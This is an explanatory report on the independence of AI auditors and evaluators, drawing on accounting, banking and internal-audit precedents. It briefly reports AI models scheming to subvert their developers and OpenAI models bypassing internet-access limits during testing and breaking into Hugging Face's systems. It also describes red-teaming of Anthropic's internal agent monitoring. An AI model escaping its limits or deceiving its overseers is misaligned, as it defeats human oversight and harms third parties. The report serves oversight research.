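# The independence of AI auditors, and how regulators use their findings

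## What independence means in an AI audit

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or runs it, against criteria set in advance, and it ends in a report. The company or team being audited is called the auditee. Each conclusion in the report is called a finding, such as that a safeguard does not work or that a hiring tool rejects more women than the rules allow. Auditing is one form of assurance, which means giving other people justified confidence in a claim about an AI system.

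Those other people include customers, insurers, regulators and members of the public. Few of them can inspect the system themselves, so they have to take the auditor's word, which is worth little if the auditee can influence it. Finance has long had this problem, and it is now pressing in AI. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices with privileges close to an employee's (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026). That same month more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed an open letter on the terms that would make such an arrangement credible (AI Evaluator Forum, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, 2026).

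*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between audit, evaluation and verification, which are often treated as synonyms. Evaluation measures or describes a property of a model, a system or the organisation behind it. Verification confirms that a particular claim is true. Assessment covers either or both, and an audit is a systematic assessment in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technology and claims. For example, a test showing that a model can write working malware is an evaluation. It becomes part of an audit when someone compares the result with a limit the developer promised to observe and checks what the developer did next.

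What counts as an AI audit has shifted over time. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests frontier models. An early Alignment Forum post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, explained that METR had never meant to claim to have audited anything. By January 2026, Brundage and colleagues counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance, but said that frontier AI auditing in their full sense did not exist yet.

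### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, classifies assessments by who performs them. In a first-party assessment, an organisation checks itself or its own product. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in what is being assessed, typically as a buyer checking a supplier. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest.

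Under the notes and examples attached to these definitions, an assessment by an outside consultant still counts as first-party if the company controls the work. The second-party examples include regulators who enforce consumer protection laws, because they represent users. Writers on AI policy use the terms more loosely. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, uses "third-party" for arrangements ranging from audits of a single use to government approval of models before release.

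Used loosely, "third party" can describe work that isn't independent. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among large developers, lists three jobs outsiders can do: confirm the developer's own tests, study the same question with different methods, and supply expertise or staff when the internal team runs short. An outside biologist who writes test questions to a developer's specifications is doing the third job. If the developer controls her work, she is doing first-party assessment in ISO's terms, even if the developer calls her a third party in its publications.

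### Independence of mind and in appearance

The terms usually used to describe independence come from accounting. The ethics code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind means an auditor can reach a conclusion without being swayed by influences that compromise judgement. Independence in appearance means the auditor has no ties so significant that a reasonable, informed outsider would probably think the auditor's judgement had been compromised. The code groups threats to both into five types, including self-interest and intimidation.

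Objectivity is broader than either. The code defines it as judgement free of bias, conflicts of interest and undue influence. Bias can arise without a financial tie, and the code's examples include confirmation bias, groupthink and the habit of trusting automated output. Objectivity and independence of mind overlap heavily, so an auditor who loses one will often lose the other, but not always. Competence is the knowledge, skill and diligence that the job requires.

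An auditor of software that ranks job applicants may be competent, objective or independent without being all three. The engineer who wrote the software is competent to test it, but she would be reviewing her own work and is known to want it to pass. A stranger chosen at random would appear fully independent, but he cannot read a table of selection rates and will repeat whatever the vendor's staff tell him. A shareholder who knows no statistics might be willing to publish a result that costs her money, which is independence of mind, but she would not appear independent because of her shares, and she is not objective if she is already convinced that machines are fairer than people. A trainee on the vendor's payroll who lacks the technical skill for the audit might weigh the evidence he understands without prejudice, then tone down his conclusion because his manager frowned.

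An outsider can check an auditor's shareholdings, contracts and past jobs, but not the auditor's state of mind. Rules on independence therefore rely largely on appearance, as do the terms now proposed for AI evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum letter calls for evaluators that no frontier company owns or governs, that do no other significant business with one, and that refuse any payment that depends on the audit's conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) likewise rules out equity in the company, and lists expertise as a separate requirement. An evaluator could meet all these terms and still hold back findings the company would dislike.

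Independent auditors also need the resources to do their work. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, argue that an evaluator with no conflicts of interest may still not be independent. Their definition requires the freedom to choose methods, interpret results and publish without undue influence, the capacity to run and repeat tests, and enough institutional support to continue the work. In twelve African evaluation projects, they found that teams that designed a test but did not control the computing, data, funding or model access behind it were at most partly independent. The definition partly guarantees that result, since a team that cannot rerun its own test does not meet it, but the practical difficulty is real. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents by an international network of government institutes, Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing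 and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and the published record shows no model runs by Kenya.

### Who assesses AI today

Evaluation of AI models starts inside the companies that develop them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, internal teams first ask whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to substantially help someone developing a biological weapon. If it has, they ask whether the safeguards reduce the remaining risk enough to proceed. Their results inform decisions about release and the reports that developers publish with their models. A company may also employ internal auditors, who check controls they neither build nor run. They are the last of the "three lines" in a common framework for corporate oversight. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, note that outsiders tend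 not to regard internal audits as credible, partly because companies rarely share the results externally.

A small group of specialist evaluators outside the AI companies mainly publish reports that present evidence and argue from it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came out of a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, so that it could assess the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside the companies. Apollo Research concentrates on scheming, in which a model covertly subverts its developer to pursue goals nobody intended. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception.

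Accounting, consulting and certification firms bring practices from older fields to AI auditing, and they often issue a formal decision. Verma and colleagues list audit firms among the external auditors of AI, along with the EU's notified bodies, which are organisations that member states designate to judge whether products meet European law. For certain high-risk systems, such as biometric ones, a notified body may examine the technical documentation and risk management, run tests, and decide whether the system conforms. Other certifiers assess a company's AI management system, meaning its procedures, and their certificates are only indirect evidence of how any one model behaves. Among frontier developers, Anthropic has engaged the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator alongside METR and SecureBio.

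An independent verification organisation, or IVO, is a private body that a government approves to assess AI systems or developers. In September 2026, California passed a law for approving IVOs, but it does not require developers to use one. Kalkar and colleagues want an IVO's findings to cover only a particular version, use and setting, so that a company cannot apply a good result for one hiring tool to its next product. They also observe that many of the new laws and bills concentrate on frontier models and catastrophic risk, which serves employers who buy screening tools rather poorly.

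Government institutes are the remaining group. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before launch. These institutes sell nothing to the companies. But Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire enough specialists or move fast enough to do the auditing alone, and they propose that private auditors do the work under public supervision.

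### Why so much rests on trust in the auditor

Much of the evidence in a frontier audit is secret, often for legitimate reasons. Anthropic explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The public therefore has to rely on the auditor's account of this evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines part of an Anthropic risk report, drew on five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. For an earlier review, METR also interviewed key employees. METR tries to mark where such material shaped its conclusions, but readers cannot assess the material for themselves.

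Few outsiders can repeat the tests. The Frontier Model Forum explains that replication may require a near-identical version of the model and full documentation, including the exact prompts and scoring rules, and that company secrets can make this difficult. Frontier models also give varying answers to the same prompt. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Two honest testers could also get different results from the same model because of who they appear to be. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, September 2026) describes an experiment in which Transluce kept the tasks the same and varied the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory.

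Agreed standards would help because readers could compare an auditor's work against them, but they are still at an early stage. The Frontier Model Forum complained in 2025 that the lack of technical standards made results hard to compare, and a year later Krywko still found no standard for a rigorous audit. Evaluators have begun by setting standards for their own working conditions. AEF-1, a 2025 document that Adan and colleagues use as a yardstick, sets minimum terms for access, resources, freedom of analysis and openness about method. Such terms can reveal when an evaluator had too little time or access, but they cannot determine how much risk is acceptable.

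### Closeness and dependence

When an auditor has too little evidence, the obvious remedy is to let it work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who see only the finished model see it too late, because a misaligned model might do damage while the company is still using it internally. It also argues that much of the risk depends on monitoring and procedures, which can't be assessed by testing the model alone. The main example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI models bypassed limits on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

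There is some evidence that this kind of access helps auditors find problems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first trial, in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The exercise revealed several previously unknown vulnerabilities. However, working on site does not guarantee full access. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, but they could not query the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data.

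In Krywko's article, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors need access to people above all, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. But he also expects auditors who are given a badge and a desk at the company to go to the Friday drinks, make friends, and find criticism harder. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". These are experienced people's judgements, not measurements, but the closeness they worry about can exist before an auditor moves in. The pool of qualified evaluators is small, and Kalkar and colleagues report that it overlaps heavily with frontier companies' staff and the evaluators they contract, and that people in these groups often share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter.

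Evaluators also depend on developers for access. Charnock and colleagues point out that on-site inspection is ordinary in nuclear power, banking and meat production, where legislation often gives inspectors a right to be there. Frontier AI evaluators have mostly gained access because a developer agreed to it. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, but even an evaluator with that much money needs a company's permission. Adan and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that researchers who rely on industry resources feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access, even when nobody censors them.

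The pilots that OpenAI announced in November 2026 show what developers are so far willing to grant assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Under the terms given in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI limits what they may see but has agreed that Apollo can explain those limits in public.

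## How pressure changes what auditors find and report

A company can influence an audit by restricting what the auditor may see. Pressure can also affect the auditor's judgement. The five threats in the accountants' code from IESBA (2025) are self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation.

### The five threats

A self-interest threat exists when money or another benefit to the auditor could sway the result. The clearest AI example is an evaluator who owns shares in the developer. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares directly, but would let other team members keep shares they disclose, because excluding every expert who owns shares might leave too few qualified people. A low fee can also be a threat. A firm that audits a hiring tool at a loss, hoping for more work from the vendor, has little time to test the tool and a reason to please the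 vendor.

A self-review threat arises when an auditor has to judge something that she or her firm did earlier. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), the head of a firm that sells AI assurance, gives the example of a company that helps design a developer's safety controls and then evaluates them. It would be partly responsible for any serious fault it found. An evaluator would face the same problem if it had sold a developer a set of tests and later had to decide whether passing them proved anything.

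Advocacy becomes a threat when an auditor promotes a client's position so far that she loses her objectivity. One of IESBA's examples is an accountant who lobbies for legislation on a client's behalf. In AI, an evaluator might tell a state legislature that a developer's safeguards make a new law unnecessary. If the safeguards failed her tests a year later, reporting the failure would contradict her testimony.

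Familiarity means that a long or close relationship has made the auditor too sympathetic to the client or too ready to accept its work. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a hostile newsletter post, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably oblige METR to step aside. Shared beliefs can raise similar doubts. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for being close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. Both pieces of evidence are relevant to independence in appearance, but neither shows that an evaluator softened a finding.

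Intimidation is pressure, real or perceived, that deters an auditor from acting objectively. Adan and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that researchers who probe AI models risk losing their access or facing legal threats. Employees can lose their jobs. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, for reasons the two sides dispute, and this may make others more careful about what they say. IESBA also counts it as intimidation when an auditor feels pressed to agree because the client knows more about the matter, and anyone who audits a frontier model is likely to be in that position.

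One arrangement can create several threats. An evaluator who depends on a developer for access has reason to please the developer and to fear offending it. The code requires accountants to consider whether a reasonable and informed outsider would find the remaining threat acceptable. If not, they must remove its cause, reduce it with safeguards or turn the work down.

### Where pressure enters an audit

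Suppose a frontier developer claims that it monitors every AI agent working inside the company and that its staff review every serious alarm. It hires a firm to check both claims before it launches its next model. Real audits have met many of the difficulties this one would face.

The developer and the audit firm first agree on the scope. The developer proposes that the firm examine the agents that write software and leave out those used in training runs, where monitoring is weaker. The firm can then honestly reach a favourable conclusion without encountering the main problem. Desai warns that customers may take a narrow finding for a broad endorsement. Kalkar and colleagues see the same difficulty in the choice of criteria. They report that a draft bill Anthropic floated to Congress would allow government action only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an AI-enabled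 attack that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. An evaluator using that standard could find many problems and still report nothing that required action.

The firm then asks for access to the raw alarm records, and the developer instead offers a summary prepared by the team that runs the monitoring. The developer may have good security reasons for this, but the auditor now depends on the people she is checking. Auditors face similar difficulties outside frontier companies. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, which relied on an outside developer for data about its algorithmic system, failed to give the state's auditor general credible, complete and timely information.

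The launch date limits how long auditors can test. Apollo Research says that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. A bad result at that point would delay a launch that the whole company is waiting for. The auditor may stop after the first reassuring result, or skip an attack that needs another week to prepare. A shortage of people has a similar effect, even when nobody is hurrying the auditors. Charnock and colleagues report that METR and Redwood Research, investigating the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, had so much material that they delegated substantial analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

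The auditor then has to judge what the results mean. Suppose the monitoring system missed 3 of her 40 simulated attacks. The developer's engineers, who know the system far better than she does, have an explanation for each miss. She could call the misses isolated exceptions or evidence that the monitoring doesn't work. An accountant could turn to an established standard, but AI auditing doesn't have one yet, so her answer depends more on what she is inclined to believe.

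Suppose an auditor decides that a developer's control has failed. She writes in her draft that the developer "does not monitor agents used in training". After the developer comments, the final version instead mentions "opportunities to extend monitoring to further environments". Both statements are true, but a board member who reads the final version will not learn that the developer's public claim about monitoring was false. IESBA forbids accountants to be knowingly associated with a report that obscures required information in a misleading way. Charnock and colleagues propose that a developer be allowed to remove sensitive details from an evaluator's report, but that the evaluator keep control of the text and state whether the missing details matter to its conclusions.

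Finally, someone decides who will see the report. Charnock and colleagues list options ranging from complete silence about the review to a detailed public account. If the developer decides, it can mislead the public about the company even when every auditor is honest and no report is altered. For example, it could commission three audits, publish the most favorable and keep the others private.

Readers may notice when pressure has made a report's wording evasive, but they cannot see a test that the auditor never ran or a question dropped from the contract. Kalkar and colleagues say that frontier companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. A company with that much control can often get a favorable report without pressuring the auditor.

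### Dishonesty and unconscious bias

Some auditors lie. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited Waste Management, which overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) recount that US regulators found Andersen had conspired to hide accurate figures from the public. But they think unconscious bias is much more common than deliberate corruption.

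Research on how people handle evidence has found that when they want a particular answer, they look for facts that support it and examine more severely any contrary fact they cannot ignore. An auditor who hopes that a model is safe might accept a passing test at once but check a failing one for errors in the set-up. Each check would be reasonable, but checking only the unwelcome results would bias the audit, and the auditor could sincerely deny the bias.

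Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested for this effect by giving five accounting problems to 139 working auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. The accounting rules gave no clear answer to any of the problems. Half the participants read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor who might put money into it. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor.

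The experiment shows that experienced auditors interpreted the same facts differently depending on whom they were told they worked for. The difference was modest, but it came from only a few words on a questionnaire, with no fee and no client to meet. These auditors also had unusual reasons for caution, because they had all recently moved from Arthur Andersen after its collapse and had signed a consent form with "Auditor independence and bias" in its title. The experiment does not show which group judged better, because the problems had no agreed answers and those told they worked for an investor may have been too strict.

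The experiment also tested whether people are readier to approve someone else's biased figure than to produce one themselves. Auditors mostly approve or reject what the client proposes, much as an evaluator does when reviewing a developer's own risk report. Moore and colleagues asked some participants to decide on the right accounting before judging the company's version, and gave others the questions in the reverse order. The order made no significant difference, so an evaluator cannot count on removing this bias by writing down her own answer first.

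Two further experiments, each with 112 paid volunteers who were not auditors, examined the effects of money and personal closeness. Each group of four had a buyer and a seller of a company, and an adviser to each. The advisers gave their clients a public report on the company's value, then gave the experimenters a private estimate, which they were told to make as impartial as possible. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and an adviser whose private estimate came within $3 million of that figure earned an extra $3.

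In the experiment on money, sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Both groups had read the same information and had a reason to be accurate. They knew their role might have affected their estimates, but not by how much. Buyers' advisers thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.13 million, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

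Some advisers received a fixed fee, some a payment that depended on their client's outcome, and some the chance of future business from the client. These differences had no significant effect on the advisers' private estimates, but they did affect the public advice. Advisers hoping for future business gave unconditional approval only 17% of the time, compared with about half the time for the others. However, two-thirds of the changes they suggested would have made the client's position more extreme, so their lower approval rate was not a sign of greater independence.

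In the experiment on closeness, every adviser received the same fixed fee. Some never met their clients, some sat beside them, and some spent a few minutes getting to know them. The advisers' private estimates again favoured their clients, at $16.5 million from sellers' advisers and $11.3 million from buyers' advisers, and closeness made no significant difference. When the advisers could bet on their accuracy, 57% bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the professors', but only 25% were that close.

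Fees and friendships may still bias auditors. With 56 advisers split among six conditions, each experiment could easily have missed a real effect, and a few dollars or a short chat is a weak substitute for a major contract or a ten-year friendship. In a field experiment in Gujarat, India, environmental auditors reported more truthfully under a scheme that changed, among other things, who chose and paid them. The advisers had also taken a side before being asked to be impartial, which makes them more like consultants who later audit a client than like auditors who are new to the client. Even so, advisers on fixed fees were biased too, so a ban on fees that depend on the result is unlikely to be enough to prevent bias.

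In their 2006 article, Moore and colleagues use "moral seduction" to describe how such biases can build up over the years without the auditor ever deciding to become corrupt. In the first year, an auditor lets a client keep a practice that is only just permissible. In the second, the client goes slightly too far, and objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision. In the third, the auditor accepts a clear violation and hopes the client will correct it before the next audit. By the fourth, both auditor and client are hiding what they have done. An AI evaluator who accepted a small gap in a developer's monitoring could follow the same path, perhaps faster, since developers release new models more often than companies publish annual accounts.

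This account also changes what counts as evidence. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) held hearings on auditors' conflicts of interest in 2000, accounting lobbyists pointed out that nobody had found a single audit tainted by consulting work. Moore and colleagues reply that biased auditors would leave no incriminating memo, because they would have no corrupt intention to record. The reply is fair, but it makes the theory almost impossible to confirm or refute from one audit. Comparing groups of auditors is more informative. An evaluator's assurance that she feels no pressure is weak evidence, and IESBA acknowledges that unconscious bias can affect even an accountant's attempt to identify threats to her judgement.

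### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in late 2001 after correcting its past profits downward by $650 million. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, had approved its accounts. Several of the five threats to independence were present. Employees moved between the two firms, which encouraged familiarity and gave auditors a reason to think about their next job. Across the profession, consulting and other non-audit services had also become more valuable than auditing, bringing the major firms 66% of their revenue and 70% of their profits by 1999.

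Andersen's Professional Standards Group was supposed to resist this pressure and hold the firm's auditors to the highest standards of accuracy and independence. When the group made recommendations about the Enron account, Andersen's most senior leaders overruled its recommendations. So at least some people inside the firm had seen grounds for concern but lacked the power to act on them.

Moore and colleagues offer moral seduction as a hypothesis about how Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts, but the case doesn't show how much of this was due to bias and how much to calculation. A single case also can't show how often auditors give in to pressure, but this one does show that exposure can destroy an audit firm. Andersen closed after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in 2002, and the Supreme Court did not overturn the conviction until three years later.

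### When silence pays

An auditor who recognizes a problem still has to decide whether to report it. The following invented figures show how that decision might look to a firm that cares only about money.

Suppose an audit firm expects $3 million in future profit from a client. An honest adverse report would raise the chance of losing that client by 40 percentage points, so its expected cost is 0.40 × $3 million, or $1.2 million. A false clean report has a 5% chance of being exposed, which would cost the firm $20 million in lawsuits and lost business, so its expected cost is 0.05 × $20 million, or $1 million. The false report is therefore $200,000 cheaper. The expected costs would be equal if the chance of exposure were 6%. At 10%, the false report's expected cost would be $2 million, and the honest report would be cheaper.

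Who chooses the auditor also matters. If someone other than the client made the choice, an adverse report might raise the chance of losing the work by only 10 percentage points. Candour would then cost the auditor an expected $300,000, and the auditor would be better off financially being candid whenever the chance of exposure was above 1.5%.

The calculation probably makes candour look easier than it is. It treats the firm as one person, but the partner in charge may lose her best client this year, while all the partners would share the $20 million loss later. Moore and colleagues also cite research showing that people who face a certain loss tend to prefer a gamble, even if they could lose more. An auditor who has persuaded herself that the report is accurate will not make the calculation at all, so a larger penalty may not change her mind.

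### Does reputation keep auditors honest?

*Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) makes the best-known argument that auditors can resist a paying client. Changing auditors is expensive, so an auditor can expect to earn more from an existing client than from a new one, and the client can threaten to take those earnings away. But an auditor caught helping one client cheat may lose the others as well, which gives it a reason to behave well. Firms with more clients have more to lose, so on this view large firms should be more independent than small ones.

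In the invented example, suppose the only cost of exposure is the loss of other clients, each worth $3 million. A firm that would lose a third of its 50 other clients risks $50 million. At a 5% chance of exposure, a false report has an expected cost of $2.5 million, so the firm does better to be candid. A firm with three other clients has at most $9 million to lose, so its expected cost is at most $450,000 and staying silent is clearly more profitable.

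Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, found no evidence that the largest accounting firms were more lenient with important clients. They studied the firms' local offices, because a client that hardly matters to a national firm may be vital to one office. Among 2,439 American companies with losses or negative cash flow, selected from a sample of 6,747, an office's more important clients were more likely to receive a formal warning that they might not survive another year. If offices were protecting their income, those clients should have received fewer warnings. In the wider sample, important clients also reported smaller accruals, which are accounting adjustments that managers can use to make profits look higher.

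Francis sent the paper to the SEC in September 2000, when it was considering whether to stop auditors from consulting for their clients. He argued that there was no evidence that reliance on a large client's fees made auditors lenient. Enron collapsed the following year. One scandal does not refute a study of thousands of companies, but this study could not have detected a slight leniency towards all clients. Reynolds and Francis compared important clients with less important ones, and assumed that auditors treated the less important ones objectively. Under DeAngelo's theory, the size, reputation and many other clients of Enron's auditor, Andersen, should also have protected it from pressure. Moore and colleagues describe the research on whether larger firms resist pressure better as inconclusive.

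A warning about a company's survival is also an unusually good test of an auditor's reputation. Within a year or so, it will be clear whether the company failed, and if it did, its investors will have a reason to sue an auditor who gave no warning. Reputation works best when failures come to light fairly soon, people can trace them to the auditor, and the auditor has other clients who would leave.

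AI audits often meet none of these conditions. The disasters that concern frontier auditors are rare, so a developer with poor controls may go for years without one, and its auditor will look competent. Other failures are common but hard to see. An applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool knows only that she didn't get the job, and the pattern appears only in data on many applicants. Even when a failure becomes public, the developer may have changed the model since the audit, so the auditor can say she examined an earlier version. If a bad control has a 5% chance of causing a visible failure, and investigators trace half of such failures to the audit, the chance of exposure is only 2.5%. In the original example, silence would then cost $500,000 and candour $1.2 million.

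The prospect of a larger catastrophe does not always give an auditor more reason to be careful, because an auditor cannot lose more than it has. Reynolds and Francis observe that a lawsuit over a 10% fall in the value of General Motors would have exceeded the annual worldwide revenue of any of the five big accounting firms. They rightly treat this as a reason for auditors to be careful. But once a failure is big enough to bankrupt an auditor, the auditor's loss stays the same even if the harm to the public is ten times greater.

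Frontier evaluators also have few possible clients, so losing one matters a great deal. Because developers choose their evaluators, an evaluator known for severity could lose work even if its severity impresses the public. Brundage and colleagues are more hopeful because they think an auditor's reputation rests almost entirely on the quality and integrity of its assessments. That may be true of a nonprofit such as METR, which has to satisfy donors and other researchers and is closely scrutinized by critics like Gyges. But outsiders can examine METR's social ties more easily than the confidential evidence behind its findings. An auditor's reputation would reflect the accuracy of its findings only if someone with access to that evidence checked them, preferably before an accident revealed any errors.

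## Separating internal reviewers from development teams

A developer's own employees can check its safety claims earliest, using confidential evidence. But they depend on the developer for their salaries, and often for shares that could be worth far more. Companies in older industries manage this conflict of interest by separating the people who check the work from those who do it, and by letting the checkers report problems to the board without going through the managers involved.

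### The three lines model

The standard description of this arrangement is the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, last revised substantially in 2020. The first line consists of the teams that make or run the product, and they are responsible for managing its risks from day to day. The second line advises those teams, sets limits for them and monitors whether they stay within the limits, as a bank's compliance department does. The third line, internal audit, examines how well everyone else is managing risk and reports to the board of directors.

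At a frontier developer, the researchers who train a model and the engineers who build products on it belong to the first line. A safety team that sets capability thresholds and watches for breaches belongs to the second. An internal auditor would check whether the safety team ran its tests before the launch, whether anyone changed the pass mark after seeing the results, and whether the directors saw the same figures as the researchers, but would not normally repeat the tests.

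Safety teams often fit more than one of these categories. A researcher who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, and then measures how often it refuses, is partly evaluating her own work. Having a colleague on another team do the measuring removes the self-review, but both may still report to an executive who wants the model launched. The IIA regards second-line work as part of management's responsibilities, even when a company keeps it at some distance from the product teams, and only internal audit is meant to be fully independent of management.

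### What makes internal audit independent

The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), in force since January 2025, set out what internal auditors' independence requires. Most of the provisions concern the head of internal audit, whom the standards call the chief audit executive. The board must authorise her appointment and removal, so a chief executive who dislikes a report cannot dismiss her without the board's consent. The board also approves her budget and her plan of work. Otherwise, management could keep her in post but leave her with too few staff and too little time to examine difficult subjects.

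The audit head's pay is less well protected. The previous edition of the standards gave board approval of her pay as one example of a proper reporting relationship. The current edition asks only that the board give management its views on her performance and pay. A chief executive could therefore follow the standards and still decide the bonus of the person who audits him. A developer that wanted stronger protection could give that decision to its directors, and could pay her in something other than company shares.

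The head of internal audit reports directly to the board and must have opportunities to meet it without senior managers present. In practice, she usually also reports to the chief executive on administrative matters such as expenses. Internal audit standards also call for unrestricted access to the data, records, people and property her work requires. At an AI company, that ought to include unedited test results, logs of AI agents working internally, and messages in which staff argued about a launch.

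The standards also presume that an auditor's objectivity is impaired if she gives assurance on an activity she was responsible for in the previous 12 months. If the chief audit executive has another ongoing role, the company has to document the safeguards. A developer that asked its audit head to also run its safety framework would need someone else to audit the framework.

Suppose an internal auditor finds that nobody monitors the agents used in training runs, and the head of research decides to leave the gap unfixed until after a launch. If the chief audit executive thinks the gap exceeds the risk the company has agreed to accept, she must discuss it with senior management. If they do not resolve it, she must take it to the board. She does not have to resolve the risk herself, and the standards give her no power to stop the launch. The directors may side with the head of research. If she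 still thinks the public is in danger, she could take her concern outside the company, but the law may or may not protect employees who do so.

Reporting directly to the board can even make internal auditors more cautious about reporting risk. Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, asked experienced internal auditors to assess the risk of fraud at a hypothetical company. Auditors who were to report to the board's audit committee gave lower assessments than those who were to report to management, apparently because they thought giving directors a high assessment was riskier for them personally. Because the case was hypothetical and concerned financial fraud, the experiment provides little evidence of how large the effect would be at an AI developer. But the auditors' fear is easy to understand if managers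 still decide the pay of auditors who embarrass them.

### Effective challenge in banking

Bank supervisors have been considering how to review technical models for longer than AI companies have. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, two US bank regulators, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7 after its Federal Reserve reference number. It covered quantitative models, such as those that estimate how many borrowers will default. Its central principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get them corrected.

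According to the guidance, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers have better incentives when they are separate from the developers and when their pay does not reward approval. They need enough technical skill to criticise the model. Their influence comes from formal authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers. Reviewers need both competence and influence, because challenge is not effective when they cannot follow the mathematics or when nobody has to answer their memos.

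A separate review can fail, as one did at JPMorgan Chase in 2012. That January, the bank's Chief Investment Office was close to its risk limits and introduced a new model for estimating how much it might lose in a day's trading. The new model roughly halved the estimate. The bank's Model Review Group, which checked such models, approved it. The portfolio it covered lost about $6 billion that year.

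The bank's own inquiry, *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* (2013), found that staff had been copying data by hand between spreadsheets, and that one formula divided by a sum instead of the average its designer had intended. It also found evidence that the review group had rushed because the Chief Investment Office was pressing for approval, and that this may have made reviewers more willing to overlook flaws they could see. Although the group did not report to the traders, it also needed enough authority to make them wait.

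In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Comptroller's office and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance, SR 26-2, which does not cover generative or agentic AI. Effective challenge is therefore a precedent that AI developers can follow, but nobody currently requires them to. Most AI developers also lack the kind of supervisors banks had, who could examine whether internal reviewers had real influence.

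### The case for internal audit at frontier developers

In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett argues for bringing internal audit into AI companies. He begins with why frontier models are hard to govern. Dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably and go unnoticed, deployed models are hard to keep from causing harm, and models can spread quickly. The risks are also hard to assess, and developers did not appear to follow established good practice in managing them.

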